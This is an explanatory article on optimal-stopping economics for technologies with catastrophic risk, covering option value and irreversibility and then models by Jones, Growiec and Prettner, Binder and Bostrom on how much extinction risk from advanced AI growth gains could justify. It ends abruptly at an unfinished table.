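# When to adopt, delay or abandon a technology that could cause a catastrophe: optimal stopping in economic growth models

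## The choice between adopting, waiting and abandoning

Some technologies could speed up economic growth or lengthen lives but could also cause an irreversible disaster. People have had this worry about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and laboratory work on dangerous pathogens. A society can adopt such a technology now, delay it until some stated condition holds, or abandon it for good. Economists treat the choice as a stopping problem, a decision about when, if ever, to take a step that ends the waiting. The same mathematics applies to deciding when to exercise a stock option or open a copper mine.

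Ordinary cost-benefit analysis handles such choices badly because it recommends any project whose expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Pindyck argued in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) that an irreversible step taken today must also be compared with taking the same step later and with never taking it. A project whose expected benefits exceed its expected costs can still be worth more if it is started later.

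### The stopping problem

Write T for the date of adoption. T = 0 means adopting now, and an infinite T means abandoning. The problem is to choose T so as to make the following as large as possible:

W(T) = E[ U(T) + e^(−ρT) × V(T) ]

Here U(T) is people's discounted welfare from now until T without the technology. V(T) is their welfare from T onwards with it, including the risk of catastrophe. E is the probability-weighted average over everything unknown today. The discount rate ρ sets how quickly the weight on future welfare falls with time. Models with only two dates use a one-period discount factor β instead. If β is 0.9, a benefit next period counts for nine tenths as much as the same benefit now. With five-year periods, that corresponds to a ρ of about 2.1 percent a year.

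T is usually a rule rather than a fixed date. For example, the rule could be to adopt the technology once the estimated chance of harm falls below 2 percent, even though nobody can say beforehand which year that will happen.

Danger enters the models through V(T). Adoption may trigger the catastrophe immediately, with a one-off probability P. If the danger persists instead, the models use a hazard rate h, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard summed over time is the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At 1 percent a year for fifty years, H is 0.5 and the probability is 39 percent. If the catastrophe ends everything of value, a constant hazard has the same effect as raising the discount rate ρ by h. One unit of welfare a year forever is worth 1/ρ without the danger and 1/(ρ + h) with it, so when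 ρ is 2 percent, a hazard of 1 percent a year cuts the value from 50 to about 33. Some technologies are dangerous for as long as they exist (a state hazard), and others only while someone is developing them further (a step hazard).

In these models, an imagined planner chooses whichever option maximises the expected welfare of the whole society. This separates what would be best from what competing firms and governments would actually do.

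The remaining consideration is irreversibility, the inability to undo adoption or its harm. Harm can remain even after adoption is reversed. For example, an operator can close a reactor, but closing it does not clean up land contaminated by an accident. If society could undo both, the planner could try the technology and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that the word is slippery, because time runs one way and every choice is irreversible in that sense. Delaying oil drilling by five years, for instance, permanently deprives people of the oil they would have used in those years. Showing that adoption is irreversible is therefore not enough, and the planner has to compare the permanent losses from adoption with those from delay.

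### A two-period example

Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is safe and minus 400 if it is harmful. The planner believes it is harmful with probability μ = 15 percent, and β is 0.9. The planner gains and loses nothing before adopting it.

Adopting now is worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25. If the planner waits a period and learns nothing, the planner faces the same gamble later, which is worth 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 today. If the planner waits and learns the truth, the planner adopts only if the technology is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.85 × 100 = 76.5.

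| Chance of harm | Adopt now | Wait, no news | Wait, learn the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 25 | 22.5 | 76.5 |
| 25 percent | −25 | 0 (abandon) | 67.5 |

The option value is the value of keeping a choice open because the decision-maker may learn something useful before choosing. Here it is 76.5 − 22.5 = 54, more than twice the value of adopting today.

At a 25 percent chance of harm, adopting the technology has a negative value. A planner who expects no news should abandon it, but one who expects news about the same technology should wait, because waiting is worth 67.5.

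Without news, the planner adopts if the chance of harm, μ, is below 20 percent and abandons if it is above, and waiting is never the best choice. If the planner will learn the truth next period, adopting at once is best only if μ is below about 2.4 percent. The threshold falls so far because waiting now lets the planner avoid the harm while delaying a safe technology by only one period. At a 15 percent risk, waiting avoids an expected harm of 60 and loses 8.5 from the delay, a net gain of 51.5 over adopting now. The size of the good outcome affects this gain only through the 8.5. Pindyck traces the general point to the economist Ben Bernanke's "bad news principle", which says that the value of waiting comes from the outcome in which one would regret having committed.

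Research adds to the value of waiting only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a year of research will move μ from 15 percent to either 10 or 19 percent. Both are below 20 percent, so the planner will adopt either way, and waiting is worth 22.5, the same as without the research.

A technology may already be harmful or harmless without anyone knowing which, or its outcome may depend on chance. Adopting either kind is worth 25 if the chance of harm is 15 percent. In the first case, the 15 percent is a belief, μ, and research can settle whether the technology is harmful. In the second, it is the probability, P, of a one-off random event whose outcome research can't predict, so only making the technology safer helps.

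### What has to change during the wait

A planner has reason to delay a risky technology only if something could change in the meantime. If the gamble will be the same next year, the planner should either adopt the technology now or abandon it, depending on whether the gamble is worth taking.

According to an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, uncertainty and irreversibility together change the usual rule only if there is also an opportunity to gather information. Whether to wait then depends on whether that information arrives with time or only through investing. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives an example of each. In the first, a project that yields $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next period, with equal odds. Ignoring interest, as Pindyck does here, investing now makes 20 cents, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls makes 60 cents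 on average. In the second, a first phase costs $1, after which the project is either complete or needs another $4, again with equal odds, and completion yields $2.80. The expected cost of completing the project is $3, which is more than it yields. But the firm can spend the first dollar and abandon the project if it needs the other $4, which makes 40 cents on average. It should start now, because waiting would reveal nothing about the project's cost.

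Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, applies this reasoning to the release of genetically modified organisms and shows that the case for holding back can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information. The analogy with Pindyck's firm is limited, because the firm can stop after spending its first dollar, while a released organism may keep spreading after it is found to be harmful.

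Safety can also change without any new information. In the example above, waiting loses 2.5 if nothing else changes. If engineers can reduce the chance of harm from 15 percent to below 14.4 percent by next period, the gain outweighs that loss. Wealth can change as well. Richer people gain less from a further rise in consumption and value their remaining years of life more, so a gamble that is worth taking for a poor society may not be worth taking once that society is rich.

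Waiting also causes losses. Society forgoes the output that the technology would have produced, and people die whom it would have saved. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) centres his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on these deaths. He compares building an AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his models, which take the standpoint of people now alive, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. A technology may also protect against other dangers, which continue while society waits. In the two-period example, all these losses have the same effect as a lower β. If waiting will reveal whether the technology is safe, a planner facing a 15 percent risk does better to wait even with a β as low as 0.3. If waiting will not reveal this, it is not worth even a small loss.

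Rivals can also make waiting less worthwhile. If another country or company adopts the technology during the wait and the harm would fall on everyone, the planner has gone without the technology's benefits and still bears the risk.

Acting and waiting can also both lead to losses that are hard to reverse, and small changes in the facts can then change which is better. Pindyck's 2001 paper considers a policy to stop emissions of a pollutant, so "adopting" there means adopting the precaution. The policy costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and prevents expected damage of $2.5 billion. In ten years society will learn whether each ton does $10 or $30 of damage a year. Waiting to find out is better than acting now by $87 million. If the pollutant decays at half the assumed speed, which makes the damage harder to undo, acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98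 million, if the pollutant decays at the original speed but society could recover 90 percent of the policy's cost by reversing it. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy, where money spent on cleaner energy is hard to recover and damage to the climate is hard to undo. An appeal to irreversibility therefore settles little without rough estimates of both losses.

The method applies when someone can delay the decision, adoption or its harm is hard to undo, and something relevant is likely to change. An analyst who forgets that new information is coming will adopt or abandon the technology too early. A sign of this mistake is an appraisal that compares adopting now with never adopting and leaves out waiting. An analyst who counts on information that never arrives will delay forever. This is probably happening if the estimate of harm has not changed in years and the analyst cannot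 name any finding that would justify adopting the technology.

### Where the idea comes from

The argument goes back to two papers published in 1974. In one of them, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher asked how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect a decision to develop. In their illustration, as Sunstein retells it, the authorities can keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. Logging would destroy the forest permanently, and nobody yet knows how much later visitors would value it. Arrow and Fisher concluded that one should reduce the estimated benefits of an irreversible decision to account for "the loss of options it entails".

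*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces every unknown with its average will take irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral. *Man of Merit* (Linnemer, 2026) describes how Henry spent the 1970s publishing theory in leading journals while also doing detailed case studies of environmental decisions.

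*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives the proof in a few lines. A planner can develop a tract of land now or leave it for a period. Let a be the later benefit of having kept the land and b the later benefit of having developed it, both unknown today.

- If the planner develops now, the later benefit is the average of b, whether or not news arrives, since nobody can act on the news.
- If the planner holds back and no news arrives, the later benefit is the larger of two averages, max(E[a], E[b]).
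- If the planner holds back and learns the truth, it is the average of the larger, E[max(a, b)].

Someone who chooses after learning the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them, and will sometimes do better. Formally, E[max(a, b)] is never smaller than max(E[a], E[b]), which is a case of Jensen's inequality. The prospect of learning more therefore raises the value of waiting but doesn't change the value of committing now. In the two-period example, it raises the value of waiting from 22.5 to 76.5, while the value of adopting now stays at 25.

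Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that this option value has the same form as the one in the theory of business investment, and that an option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. The two values differ slightly, however, as *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains. The environmental one is the value of learning to someone who has held back, while the investment one is the net value of holding back when learning is possible. In the example at 15 percent risk, the environmental value is 54 and the investment value is 51.5.

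The theorem shows only that the prospect of learning makes commitment less attractive, not that one should wait. Fisher and Hanemann prove it for an all-or-nothing choice and assume that learning does not depend on developing first. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that when the planner can choose any amount of development, the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails if people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one date to another.

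The size of the effect also varies. Fisher and Hanemann estimated it for a remote mountain tract in Mexico, where a search had found a perennial wild relative of corn that might be useful in breeding. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.1 billion, that of preserving it at $0.76 billion, and the option value at $328 million. Sufficiently profitable development would still be justified, but its immediate benefits would have to exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million, whereas a planner who ignored learning would accept any margin above zero.

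### From firms to catastrophes

Economists who study companies reached a similar rule by asking why firms are slow to adopt inventions. In Jensen's *Adoption and diffusion of an innovation of uncertain profitability* (1982), a firm receives a free signal about an innovation each period, revises its belief, and adopts once it is confident enough that the innovation will be profitable. McCardle's *Information Acquisition and the Adoption of New Technology* (1985) made the signals costly, which added a second threshold at which the firm stops gathering information and rejects the innovation. Ulu and Smith's *Uncertainty, Information Acquisition, and Technology Adoption* (2009) presents McCardle's rule as three bands of expected benefit. The firm adopts in the top band, rejects in the bottom one, and gathers information in between. Hoppe's *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002) surveyed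 the models that followed Jensen's and McCardle's and found the same lesson as in the two-period example. Uncertainty by itself can speed up adoption or slow it down, depending on how optimistic the firm is, while the chance to resolve the uncertainty always favours delay.

The firm in McCardle's model sometimes adopts a bad technology or rejects a good one, even when it follows the best possible rule, because at some point further evidence costs more than it is worth. A firm that adopts a bad technology loses its investment, and its competitors learn from watching. In some of the models in Hoppe's survey, every firm therefore hopes that another will go first.

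That arrangement fails in a catastrophe, because the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision and, if it is large enough, no bystander is left to learn from it. The thresholds still exist, but their error rates need closer scrutiny. A planner with accurate beliefs who adopts whenever μ falls to 2 percent will release a harmful technology one time in fifty. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the loss compares with the ordinary gains from growth. The two-period example assumed that the loss was four times those gains.

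## Deciding whether the growth is worth the risk at all

How bad extinction would be relative to the gains from growth depends on how much people value staying alive compared with getting richer. Economists can estimate this from the choices people make about ordinary risks, and then calculate how large a chance of extinction a given amount of growth would justify.

The calculation applies when waiting would change nothing, so the planner must choose whether to adopt the technology, limit its use or abandon it. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) examines this choice for AI that can speed up research. In the first model, the danger lasts only while the AI is in use, so the planner chooses how long to use it. In the second, society takes the whole risk on the day it adopts the AI.

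### Choosing how long to use it

Suppose AI makes consumption per person grow at g = 10 percent a year while it is in use, far above the 2 percent that the United States has averaged over the past 150 years. Using it also carries a constant hazard rate h of human extinction. When use stops, the danger ends and people keep the consumption they have gained. Jones simplifies further by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If the planner chooses τ years of use and humanity survives, everyone consumes c = c₀e^(gτ) from then on, where c₀ is consumption today. Expected welfare is

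e^(−hτ) × N × u(c) / ρ

The first factor is the probability of survival, N is the number of people, and u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c, on a scale where being dead counts as zero. Welfare is highest where its derivative with respect to τ is zero, which happens when h × u(c) = g × c × u′(c). Dividing both sides by h × c × u′(c) gives the rule:

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/h

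The value of a year of life, v(c), is how much consumption a person would give up to live one more year, measured in years of their own consumption. Using the AI for another year brings an expected loss of h × v, where h is the yearly risk of catastrophe, and a gain of g. If v is 6, h is 1 percent and g is 10 percent, the loss is 6 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so the planner keeps using the AI. As people get richer, v rises, and the planner stops when v reaches 10 because the loss then equals the gain. Population and the discount rate don't affect the rule because they scale the loss and the gain equally.

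Jones takes the starting value of 6 from US policy. Regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, about six times average consumption of $40,000. With v at 6, the planner should start using the AI only if h is below 10/6 percent a year, or about 1.7 percent.

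How long to continue depends on the curvature of utility, γ. The benefit of an extra dollar falls in proportion to c^(−γ). When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1 (log utility) and a quarter as much if γ is 2. The utility function is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The constant ū makes life better than death. Jones measures consumption so that today's level is 1 and sets ū so that v starts at 6. With log utility, ū is 6 and v = 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when log c is 4. Consumption is then 55 times today's, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The cumulative hazard over those years is 0.4, so the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With γ = 2, ū is 7 and v = 7c − 1, so v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, after four and a half years.

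| Curvature γ | Rise in consumption, h = 1% | Years of use, h = 1% | Chance of extinction, h = 1% | Years of use, h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

Every entry in the last column is zero because 2 percent is above the 1.7 percent limit. A planner with log utility therefore goes from using the technology for forty years to not using it at all when the estimated hazard doubles.

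The case for using the AI for forty years is also weaker than it looks. Expected utility per person per year rises from 6 without the AI to 6.55 after twenty years of use and 6.70 after forty. Stopping after twenty years secures more than three quarters of the gain, with an 18 percent chance of extinction instead of 33 percent. A planner with any doubt about h has good reason to stop early.

Two of the model's assumptions favour long use. The first is that the economy doesn't grow without AI. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, which in one case reduces the best period of use from 37 years to 15. The second is that the danger ends when use ends. If nobody can withdraw the technology once it exists, a short period of use is not an option.

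### Taking the risk once

Jones's second model removes that option. The planner either rejects the AI or adopts it permanently, and adoption kills everyone immediately with probability P. If humanity survives, growth rises from 2 percent to 10 percent a year in one version of the model, while in another consumption becomes infinite at once, which economists call a singularity.

People also die individually in this model, at a rate m of 1 percent a year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date. If b is the birth rate, population grows at b − m, so the planner in effect discounts utility per person at r = ρ − b + m. Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent, which makes r 2 percent.

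Write U₀ for welfare without the AI and U₁ for welfare with it if the catastrophe does not happen. Adoption is worthwhile if (1 − P) × U₁ is larger than U₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

P* = 1 − U₀/U₁

The case of infinite consumption with γ = 2 can be worked out by hand. Yearly utility per person is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Infinite consumption gives 7 every year, so at a 2 percent discount rate U₁ is 7/0.02 = 350. Without the AI, people start 1 short of the maximum, and ordinary growth shrinks the shortfall by 2 percent a year. The total discounted shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so U₀ is 325. The cutoff P* is 25/350, or 7.1 percent.

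The same answer comes from multiplying one seventh by one half. Infinite riches can supply only the missing seventh of the highest possible utility, and ordinary growth would make up half of that anyway, once the planner discounts the future. In general, when mortality does not change,

P* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × r/(r + (γ − 1)g₀)

where g₀ is growth without the AI. If the AI brings 10 percent growth instead of infinite consumption, a shortfall of 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 remains. U₁ is then 341.7 and the cutoff is 4.9 percent. Going from 10 percent growth to unlimited wealth therefore justifies only about two more percentage points of risk.

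| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halves | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that most economists work with values above 1. Many empirical estimates lie between 1 and 2, so reporting only the results for γ = 1 and γ = 2 leaves out much of the plausible range. At γ = 1.5, his formula gives a cutoff of 10 percent for 10 percent growth, and his first model gives eight years of use with an 8 percent chance of extinction.

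### Why longer lives count for more than riches

An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. If it halves mortality to 0.5 percent a year, life expectancy doubles to 200 years. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent.

Most of the jump comes from the fall in the effective discount rate, r, from 2 to 1.5 percent. This makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more, because 1/0.015 is a third larger than 1/0.02. A planner could then lose a quarter of the larger amount and be no worse off than before. Halving mortality with no extra growth would justify a risk of 26 percent, and raising growth to 10 percent would add only three percentage points.

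Extra consumption has diminishing returns, unlike extra years of life. With γ = 2, someone who already gets 6 units of utility a year can gain at most 1 more from any amount of wealth, but another year of life brings at least 6. In the 2025 lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television and that people "need more years of life to enjoy already high living standards". A summary of an earlier lecture in the Princeton series Markus' Academy (2023) describes the choice as "lives vs lives". A person's chance of surviving for t years is e^(−(h+m)t), so the same risk of death matters equally to that person whether it comes from cancer or from AI.

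The 29 percent cutoff applies only if AI causes the whole fall in mortality. If ordinary medicine would have cut mortality to 0.75 percent without AI, the cutoff drops to about 18 percent. Comparing future medicine with AI to today's medicine without it therefore justifies too much risk. An appraisal that makes this mistake is easy to spot because it holds mortality constant in the no-AI case.

Lower discounting reduces the risk cutoff if mortality stays the same but raises it if lives get longer. Jones reduces ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which puts much more weight on later generations. For infinite consumption with γ = 2 and no change in mortality, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as r does. People would eventually become rich anyway, so as discounting falls, getting rich early matters less relative to the long future that extinction would destroy.

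If mortality halves, the same change in discounting raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent. The effective discount rate is 0.55 percent without the AI and 0.05 percent with it, so the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much. The cutoff reaches 91 percent partly because the birth rate stays constant while people live longer, which makes the population grow faster forever. Jones checks the result with a simpler case, in which the same number of people are born each year, nobody discounts the future, and lives become twice as long. The population then doubles and the cutoff is 50 percent, so longer lives justify an enormous risk even without permanent population growth.

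### How much depends on the value of life

The estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption has changed little as prices and incomes have risen. The US Department of Transportation puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, or $355,000 a year over forty years. GDP per head in the United States is about $86,000 (Stanford GSB, 2026). Consumption is roughly 70 percent of that, or $60,000, so the ratio is about six.

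The assumed value of a year of life affects some cutoffs far more than others. With γ = 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 12.5 percent if a year of life is worth three years of consumption and 3.8 percent if it is worth twelve. For 10 percent growth with halved mortality, the same change lowers the cutoff only from 32 to 27 percent, because valuing life more then raises both the loss from a catastrophe and the gain from living longer.

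The first model's result is more sensitive to the assumed value. With log utility and a hazard of 1 percent a year, a value of three would justify using the technology for seventy years, despite an even chance of extinction, while a value of twelve would justify not using it at all.

### Why another model gives far lower cutoffs

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a much more cautious conclusion from a similar calculation. P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The paper considers AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. The scenarios differ in whether such AI arrives, whether it takes over society's main decisions, whether its goals fit human welfare, and whether it can correct its goals if they later prove harmful.

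Without a takeover, human decision-making holds growth to 1.75 percent a year in their model. With one, growth could reach 20 to 30 percent, but extinction could follow at once or decades later. In their preferred case γ is 1.5, ρ is 3 percent and growth after a takeover is 30 percent. The planner should then develop the AI only under these conditions:

- If the risk comes all at once at takeover, it must be below 0.28 percent.
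- If extinction is certain at some later date, that date must be at least 196 years away.
- If there is a 0.003 percent risk at takeover and a further risk fifty years later, the later risk must be below 1.2 percent.
- If the hazard rate keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never develop it.

Most of the difference between Growiec and Prettner's results and Jones's comes from the value of life. The curvature of utility, to which Growiec and Prettner attribute the low tolerance for risk, also matters. Jones adjusts ū for each γ so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. The value of a year of life then rises steeply with γ, as the table shows for a discount rate of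 3 percent and growth of 30 percent.

| Curvature γ | Cutoff in Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Cutoff if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

At consumption of $40,000, a value of 430 means a person would give up about $17 million for one more year of life. Nobody's behaviour suggests anything like that, so the 16 percent cutoff is better supported than the 0.28 percent one. Before relying on such a cutoff, an analyst should work out the value of a year of life it implies and compare it with what people pay to avoid ordinary risks.

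With the value of life corrected to six, the planner in the preferred case would accept certain extinction after about 63 years instead of 196. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after year 63 has only about 15 percent of the weight it would have if it started today. Many of today's children would still be alive when extinction came. A planner who finds this unacceptable has a reason to reject the discount rate, whatever the value of life.

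### Where the risk figures come from

Jones says that the hazards of 1 and 2 percent in his first model are "completely made up". In his second model, he instead calculates the highest acceptable risk, which readers can compare with their own estimate of the actual risk. Growiec and Prettner list estimates ranging from below 0.01 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95 percent (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). "Superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, give 0.38 percent.

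The cutoffs still help show which disagreements matter. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.38 percent should adopt and someone who puts it at 50 percent should not, whether or not the technology lengthens lives. For someone who puts it at 10 or 20 percent, the answer depends on how much the technology would reduce mortality, so evidence about medicine would help them more than a more precise estimate of the risk.

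Many published estimates also give the overall chance of catastrophe, which counts the cases where the dangerous technology never arrives. The planner needs the chance of catastrophe if the promised growth is real. In an example from Growiec and Prettner where each of four branches has even odds, the overall chance of doom is 19 percent, but the chance after a takeover is 75 percent. Comparing the 19 percent with a cutoff meant for the chance of doom after a takeover would understate the danger by a factor of four. Jones adds that growth and danger probably go together, because an AI powerful enough to transform the economy is also more likely to be powerful enough to destroy it.

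Jones also replies that even a small risk justifies a large effort to reduce it. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which Stanford GSB notes is more than a year's GDP per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) later finds that heavy spending on safety is usually justified even if one gives no weight to future generations.

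### Rich and poor people want different cutoffs

People who agree about the risk can also differ on whether to accept it, so a single cutoff won't suit everyone. In Jones's models the value of a year of life rises with consumption, so poorer people should accept more danger for the same growth. With γ = 2, a person at average US consumption would accept a risk of up to 7.1 percent for infinite wealth. At half that consumption, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption and the cutoff is 14 percent. At twice the average, the cutoff is 3.6 percent.

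Jones presents this as a result of the model and does not try to settle whose cutoff should count. In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, he suggested that poorer countries might be more willing than the United States to accept the risk. He also warned that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner share that worry and expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the decision for everyone.

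The formula can't simply be extended to the poorest countries. With γ = 2 and US values, utility is negative below one seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. This implies that people who live on less would be better off dead, which they plainly don't believe. A planner who wants a cutoff for the whole world therefore needs estimates of the value of life from those countries. The models also give everyone the same growth rate. If most of the new wealth went to people who are already rich, the gain in welfare would be smaller, but everyone would still face the danger.

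### Extinction and separate deaths

In both models, the death of 10 percent of the population is as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people think the second is worse. He justifies the equivalence by noting that each individual faces a 10 percent chance of dying in either case, but he accepts that treating extinction as worse could lower the cutoffs.

For a planner who also counts later generations, the equivalence depends on an assumption about births. The survivors in the second model have children at the same rate as before, so a society that loses a tenth of its people stays a tenth smaller than it would have been, whereas a real population might recover. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines this difference. A purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish their own death from human extinction, but a planner does, because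 births can replace people who die separately and nobody is born after extinction. If births exactly balance deaths, individual mortality disappears from the planner's discount rate and only the extinction hazard remains.

The 29 percent cutoff depends on the birth rate staying the same when mortality halves, because only then does r fall from 2 to 1.5 percent. If the birth rate falls by half a percentage point too, population growth does not change, r remains at 2 percent and the cutoff returns to 4.9 percent. People live twice as long, but fewer of them are born, and a planner who adds up utility at each date sees no gain.

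Someone who cares only about their own life would still accept a 29 percent risk if they discount their own future at 1 percent a year on top of mortality. The case for taking a risk of more than one in four must therefore rest on either the interests of people already alive or the value of a larger population.

### People not yet born

Counting only the interests of people already alive can justify far larger risks if the technology lengthens their lives enough. Bostrom counts only those interests and assumes much larger gains in life expectancy, and he finds that a risk of catastrophe of up to 97 percent would be acceptable.

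Counting future people can raise or lower the cutoff. A commenter in the online discussion *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth* objects that the analysis leaves out most of what extinction would destroy, including a vast future in space and possibly digital people. Jones does consider the long-run future by lowering the discount rate. If the technology only makes people richer, greater concern for later generations lowers the cutoff towards zero, as the commenter would want. The cutoff rises if the technology also lengthens lives, because those generations benefit too.

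Jones, however, does not let AI change the birth rate. The blogger harsimony (2024) points out in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* that a technology able to double lifespans could probably change birth rates too. In the model, the value of the future is proportional to 1/(ρ − n), where ρ is the discount rate and n is the population growth rate, so it grows without limit as n approaches ρ. A planner who expected AI to bring fast enough population growth would adopt it even if extinction were almost certain.

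harsimony tries several ways of valuing a larger population, with growth rising from 1 to 2 percent a year. If every additional person counts equally, the cutoff is 52 percent. If utility rises with the logarithm of population, it is 36 percent, and with still faster diminishing returns it is 8 percent. Market behaviour offers little help in choosing among these, because what people pay to protect their own lives says nothing about how much it matters that additional people come to exist.

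## Deciding how long to wait while the technology is made safer

Even if a technology is worth its risk, it may be better to adopt it later. The cutoffs in the previous section apply to a choice between adopting a technology now and never adopting it, with the danger held fixed. If engineers can reduce the danger, the planner also has to decide whether another year of their work is worth another year without the technology.

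### Two dangers to humanity

In 2021 Damon Binder published a very simple model of this choice, which Bostrom lists among the forerunners of his own. Humanity runs a background hazard h of extinction from causes such as nuclear war. A superintelligence would remove that hazard if it worked, but launching it would cause extinction with probability P, and P falls as safety research goes on. The planner chooses the launch date t that gives humanity the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch:

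e^(−ht) × (1 − P)

Another year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a proportion h and raises the second. The planner should therefore keep waiting as long as the chance of a successful launch, 1 − P, grows by a proportion larger than h each year.

Suppose P falls at a constant proportional rate k. When k is 0.1, safety research removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The chance of success then grows by kP a year, and the planner should launch when kP = h × (1 − P), or

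P = h/(h + k)

With h at 0.1 percent a year and k at 0.1, the planner should launch once the risk has fallen to 1 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, that takes 39 years. In this model, the planner should never wait forever if h stays constant, because humanity would eventually go extinct.

How long to wait depends on whose survival counts. A government might face a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war. If it cared only about its own country, it would launch the technology at a 9 percent risk of catastrophe. Individual people face a higher annual risk of death because they age.

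### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom's models count only people now alive, so the danger of waiting is that they die of ordinary causes first. He begins by comparing launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year, which would give people another 1,400 years on average.

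Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − P) × 1,400 is more than 40, which gives the 97 percent cutoff from the previous section. The cutoff is this high almost entirely because success would bring such a long life. If success brought 60 years instead of 1,400, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should launch at a 97 percent risk, since the calculation leaves out the option of waiting and gives no weight to generations not yet born. He also says that his models do not support any particular policy, because nobody controls the launch date and trying to pause could backfire. For example, a pause might push the work towards less careful developers or become a permanent ban.

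### The waiting rule

To add the option of waiting, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the death rate after a successful one. Here m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The planner can weigh up one more year of waiting by measuring everything as a share of the long life that success would bring:

- Safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by kP.
- People live one more ordinary year before the launch, which is worth one year out of 1,400, or m₁.
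- A share m₀ of people die during the year, and each of them would have had a chance 1 − P of getting the long life, so the loss is m₀ × (1 − P).

Waiting stops being worthwhile when the first two add up to no more than the third. Solving for P gives the launch threshold, L:

L = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

The planner waits while the risk is above L and launches when it reaches L. If k is zero, the risk never falls, L is 97 percent, and the rule is the same as for the choice between launching now and never launching.

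If the starting risk is 50 percent and k is 0.1, the threshold L is 19 percent, and the risk takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. If k is 1 instead, research removes 63 percent of the remaining risk each year, so the risk reaches the lower threshold of 2.4 percent in three years. If k is 0.01, L is 69 percent. The starting risk is already below that, so the planner should launch at once.

| Starting risk | Wait if k = 0.01 | Wait if k = 0.1 | Wait if k = 1 |
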